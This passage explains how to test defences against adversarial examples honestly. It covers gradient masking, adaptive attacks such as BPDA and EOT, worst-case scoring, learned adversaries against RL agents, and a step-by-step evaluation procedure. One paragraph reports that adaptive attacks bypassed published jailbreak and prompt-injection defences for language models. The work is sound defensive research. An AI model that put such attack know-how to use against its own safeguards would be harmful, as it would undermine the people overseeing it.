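Running more attacks of the same kind might not have exposed the problem. Zhong and Liu also tested a network that combined PGD₀ training with the TRADES penalty. Its accuracy was between 27.3% and 85.1% under five gradient-based attacks, but only 4.9% under Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients.

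*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a similar split for sTRADES, the network trained on images altered by Sparse-PGD. Each attack was tested on 2,000 images and could change 20 pixels per image.

| Attack on sTRADES | How it uses gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | follows them | 85.8% |
| PGD₀ | follows them | 85.1% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | follows them | 84.0% |
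| GreedyPixel | ranks pixels once, at the start | 83.3% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | follows them | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | not at all | 61.4% |
| GRS | for suggestions, which it then checks | 58.0% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack and GRS together | | 56.3% |

A tester who ran only the first five attacks would have got roughly similar results from each, all at least 24 points too high. On this network, the gradient's predictions of how much each new pixel would help correlated slightly negatively (−0.13) with the true effects.

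### How a model can hide its gradients

Misleading gradients like these are a sign of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the limits that the developers had set.

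Some of these defences included a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they ran the network but computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of it, a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this encoding from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone gives about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust, probably because the attack used in its training was too weak.

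Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its developers had called an attack on a larger range of random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions of the image, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence passes the image through a long chain of computations. PixelDefend repairs an image before classifying it, and its accuracy under attack fell from a reported 46% to 9% once BPDA replaced the repair step in the gradient calculation. But Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training with PGD.

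They also listed five test results that suggest gradient masking:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One gradient step does more damage than many | A good search over many steps should do at least as well |
| An attack without gradients beats one with full access | An attacker with full access could run the same search |
| An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images | It could replace the image with one from another class |
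| Random sampling succeeds where a gradient attack fails | Following a useful gradient should beat guessing |
| A much larger budget hardly helps | It allows every earlier change and many more |

The second result is weaker evidence when the budget limits the number of pixels. Gradient steps work poorly under this kind of budget, so Sparse-RS slightly outperforms Sparse-PGD even on some undefended networks. A gap of about 20 points, as on sTRADES, is harder to explain that way.

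These signs can appear in a published test without anyone acting on them. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre, a defence whose original test showed higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. The test included no gradient-free attack and no attack designed for the defence. According to the paper's title, fixing one line of code broke Sabre.

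A badly configured attack can also produce a warning sign. In Mohan and colleagues' benchmark, a DQN agent landing a simulated spacecraft kept 79.3% of its normal score under FGSM and 84.8% under PGD, averaged over several budgets. They suggest that a single step is enough to change the agent's decisions. But their PGD takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. If it starts from the clean observation, a value reaches its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. PGD may also have changed more actions without choosing more harmful ones. Either way, the PGD result is weak evidence of how robust the agent is.

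Andam and colleagues found a fault in the original SA-Reg program, which searches for the observation that changes an agent's action most. The search starts at the clean observation, where the gradient is zero, so it needs random noise to move away from that point. The program scaled this noise incorrectly, and most later programs contain the same error because they built on its code.

A defence can show none of the five warning signs and still mask gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about defences that inject random noise into a network. Researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient proof that a defence does not mask gradients, although Athalye and colleagues had said when they published it that it does not cover every case.

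### Attacks designed for the defence

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack.

By 2020, nearly all new defences included some test of this kind, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 of these defences and defeated them all. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

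One of the 13 was a defence against few-pixel changes. It compresses an image to its strongest wave patterns and classifies the reconstruction. Its developers reported more than 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels. This was implausible because changing 25 pixels can make people read a different digit. The developers had created adversarial examples for an undefended network, then checked whether compression repaired them. Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing few-pixel attack on the compression and the network together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

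Another defence trained a network to map the images of each class close to a fixed point, and classified new images by the nearest point. PGD with the standard loss reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24%. With the same budget, Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to below 0.5% by changing each image so that the network's output moved toward the fixed point of a wrong class, trying every wrong class in turn. Their loss was more effective because it measured the distance to a wrong class's point, which the attacker had to reduce to cause a misclassification.

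"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" used attacks that were consistently simpler than those in the defences' original tests. It argues that nobody can fully automate the design of such attacks, since no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences. An automatic ensemble such as sparse-AutoAttack is therefore a good minimum, but it cannot replace an attack designed for the particular defence.

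Tests on agents often omit this step. Mohan and colleagues compute each perturbation on the agent alone and then pass the altered observation through the defence. In the spacecraft task under PGD, averaging the last three observations raised a SAC-trained agent's score from 59.0% to 75.2% of normal. An attacker who knew about the averaging could add the same perturbation to three observations in a row, and the average would preserve it in full. The gain therefore shows protection only against an attacker who does not account for the defence.

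Defences for language models have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks are prompts that make a model break its rules, and prompt injections are hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads.

### Why one successful attack is enough

Suppose a network classifies nine of ten test images correctly, and a tester runs three attacks on it.

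| Attack | Images it breaks | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 50% |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 60% |
| C | 6, 7 | 70% |
| Any of the three | 1 to 7 | 20% |

Accuracy averages 60% over the three attacks and is 50% under the strongest one. But an attacker with full access can try all three on each image and use whichever works. Only images 8 and 9 withstand all three attacks, so the robust accuracy is 20%.

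Averaging also rewards bad testing. If the tester adds a fourth attack that never works, the network scores 90% against it and the average rises to 67.5%, although the network is no safer. The worst-case figure stays at 20%.

Let $c_a(x_i)$ be 1 if the network classifies image $i$ correctly both before and after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a c_a(x_i),$$

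which takes the worst attack for each image before averaging over the $N$ images.

Testing with two attacks can give a substantially lower robust accuracy than testing with either alone, even when the two seem equally strong. When attacks could change 50 pixels per image, an ImageNet transformer called XCiT had 28.4% robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack and 26.4% under GRS. Its robust accuracy fell to 23.4% when both were used, because each broke images that the other missed. Near-copies of one attack add much less, since they tend to fail on the same images.

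This way of counting needs care when a defence is randomised. Tramèr and colleagues found one that misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. At 10%, submitting the same unaltered image 20 times would give a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of at least one mistake. If a real attacker can keep resubmitting an image, this is a weakness. If not, the tester should run the network several times on each altered image. For some randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues also reported a stricter result, which counted an image as broken only if the network misclassified it in all ten runs.

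### Learned adversaries need tuning for each agent

Tests that use learned adversaries can also fail because the strength of these adversaries depends heavily on their training settings. A poorly trained adversary does little damage, which makes the agent look robust.

Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with 30 to 216 in earlier studies. Of these, 432 used Robust Sarsa, 600 used SA-RL and 1,296 used PA-AD. The PA-AD attackers covered 432 combinations of settings, with three random seeds each.

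To check whether so many were necessary, they attacked six defences with the same 432 PA-AD configurations and selected the strongest 5% (about 22) against each defence. They compared these lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of configurations on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 22 that shared four configurations would score 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so the settings that work best against one defence are a poor predictor of those that work best against another. A developer who tunes attackers on an older defence and reuses them on a new one may therefore overestimate the new one's robustness.

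The table shows the HalfCheetah robot's return under the strongest attacker of each type.

| Defence | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 | 1,934 | 2,115 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,119 | 4,282 | 4,111 |

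WocaR-RL had the highest return without an attack but the lowest under attack, falling from 5,666 to −89, while Advis fell only from 4,781 to 4,111. No attack type was strongest against every defence. The choice of attack mattered even more for PA-ATLA on the Walker2d robot, where its return was 4,701 under SA-RL and 3,737 under PA-AD, the kind of adversary it had trained with, but only 1,624 under Robust Sarsa.

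Advis is Andam and colleagues' own method, and its lead on HalfCheetah is small. RADIAL kept a return only 83 points lower, at 4,028, and both results varied by several hundred points. Andam and colleagues also chose each defence's final settings using the same attackers that produced the reported results. This probably makes all six defences look better than they are, much as choosing a model by its test score would. They could have tested the defences more cleanly by holding back some attackers until the settings were final.

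Evaluating the six defences took about 8,300 CPU-hours per environment, or three and a half days on 100 processor cores, excluding the search for good defence settings. Sampling attacker settings at random takes less computation than searching the full grid. Andam and colleagues tested this using Robust Sarsa on PA-ATLA, with 7 to 56 random configurations. None of the random searches found a stronger attack than the full grid did, but the larger ones came closer.

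### Means and tails

An average over thousands of attackers can hide the few that defeat an agent. Suppose 100 attackers each try to disrupt two agents. Agent A gets a return of 4,000 against 98 of them and 0 against the other two, for an average of 3,920, while agent B gets 3,000 against all 100.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all attackers | 3,920 | 3,000 |
| Median | 4,000 | 3,000 |
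| Mean over the worst 10% | 3,200 | 3,000 |
| Mean over the worst 5% | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Minimum | 0 | 3,000 |

A has the better mean and median, although anyone who finds one of the two successful attackers can stop it completely. This happened in practice when Andam and colleagues compared five agents. The agent with the best mean and median scored almost nothing against some attackers.

They therefore report the minimum and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean over a chosen share of the worst attackers. The choice of share can change the ranking. On Walker2d, Advis did better than SA-Reg when the share was 2% or less, and worse when it was larger.

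CVaR still depends on which attackers the tester includes. If the tester adds 100 harmless attackers to the example, agent A's mean over the worst 5% rises from 2,400 to 3,200, just as adding a useless attack raised the average for the ten images. The minimum does not change, which makes it the better measure when an attacker can search for good settings. But the minimum depends on a single attacker, and the lowest of many noisy results is partly due to chance. Rerunning the strongest attacker on new episodes would correct for that chance effect.

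### Changes absent from training

An attacker can use a kind of change that a defence was not trained on. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) created ImageNet-UA to test image classifiers on attacks absent from their training, including four new ones. The defences they tested gave little protection against these attacks, and the usual ℓ∞ tests measured only a narrow part of robustness. MultiRobustBench, a later benchmark cited in *Position* (2024), measures robustness against multiple attacks.

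*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen adversary as one that can make every change used in training and some others. For example, a model might train on ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 and face changes of up to 12/255. Its true robust accuracy can't be higher against the 12/255 attacker, who can also make every change allowed under the 8/255 limit.

Some unfamiliar attacks still fall within the budget a network was trained with. The sTRADES network trained with a budget of 120 pixels, yet it resisted the 5 × 5 patch poorly, although the patch covers only 25. A change to one row of 32 pixels is also within that budget, but projected Sparse-PGD restricted to such changes left sTRADES with 54.6% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for a network trained on rows.

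A successful attack disproves a robustness claim only if the claim covers that kind of attack. If a developer claims robustness to any change of up to 20 pixels, a successful 18-pixel patch disproves the claim for that image. A successful rotation does not disprove it, but reveals a danger that the claim leaves out. Similarly, an opponent that beats an agent using only legal moves reveals a danger that a claim about altered observations leaves out.

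### A test procedure

The steps below draw on the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and on the failures described above. The quick checks come first because an error in the test setup would make the results of the slower ones meaningless.

1. State the threat model and a claim that a test could disprove, such as "at least 50% robust accuracy when an attacker with full access changes up to 20 pixels". Otherwise, developers can dismiss any successful attack as outside the claim.

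2. Measure performance without an attack, and reproduce a published result for a known model. Sabre's developers reported 30% accuracy for an existing PGD defence that should have scored above 90%, which was enough to show that something was wrong with the test. The clean score also shows what the defence costs. In Mohan and colleagues' benchmark, two defences pushed the DQN agent's score below zero, while no attack on the undefended agent cost it more than about a fifth of its score.

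3. Add random noise of the permitted size. This takes almost no effort and can reveal a model that is fragile or gives inconsistent answers. It also provides a minimum that every real attack should beat.

4. Run FGSM, then PGD with more and more steps until the result stops changing. Try several step sizes and random starts. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. If FGSM does more damage than PGD, find out why before continuing.

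5. Increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero. If a model still scores well when every value may change by 0.5, enough to turn any image grey, the attack is failing. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined had reported nearly 40% accuracy at that limit.

6. Run at least one attack that uses only the model's scores and one that uses only its final label. Both can work where gradients are misleading. For a pixel budget, run sparse-AutoAttack and GRS, since each breaks images that the other misses.

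7. Design an attack on the complete defence, including any step that cleans or checks the input. Use BPDA where a step has no useful gradient and EOT where it is random. Remove the parts of the defence one at a time to find out which ones provide the protection, then target those parts.

8. For an agent, train several types of learned adversary on that particular agent, with many settings for each. If other players share its environment, train an opponent as well. Perturbing observations would not have revealed that KataGo misjudges rings of stones.

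9. Combine the results by taking the worst case for each input. For an agent, report the minimum return over all attackers and the mean over the worst few percent. Also report the number of attackers and their settings, because a small or poorly tuned set makes any agent look better.

10. Test other kinds of change, such as patches, rows, rotations and larger budgets. Report these results separately and state which ones the original claim covers.

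11. Publish the code and the trained model, and repeat the adaptive attack whenever the defence changes. A repair may stop only the attack that prompted it, as happened with the retrained Go programs.

Developers should not count a defence as a success merely because it makes an attack take longer. Athalye and colleagues give the example of two equally robust defences, where finding an adversarial example takes one second against one and ten seconds against the other. Testers may need to limit an attack to a few thousand steps for practical reasons, but it is not reasonable to assume that an attacker has the same limit.

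A defence that passes every step may still be vulnerable, because no number of failed attacks can rule out the single success that would disprove a claim of robustness. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound.

Testing on a limited number of episodes also leaves uncertainty. If an agent completes 300 attacked episodes without a failure, its failure rate under those same attacks could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

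Attacks on 20 scattered pixels lowered the accuracy of sTRADES to 56.3% at worst, but two small patches within the same budget lowered the accuracy of what appears to be the same network to 46.7%. An accurate summary would give the accuracy as "at most 46.7%" and list the attacks and the number of steps used for each.
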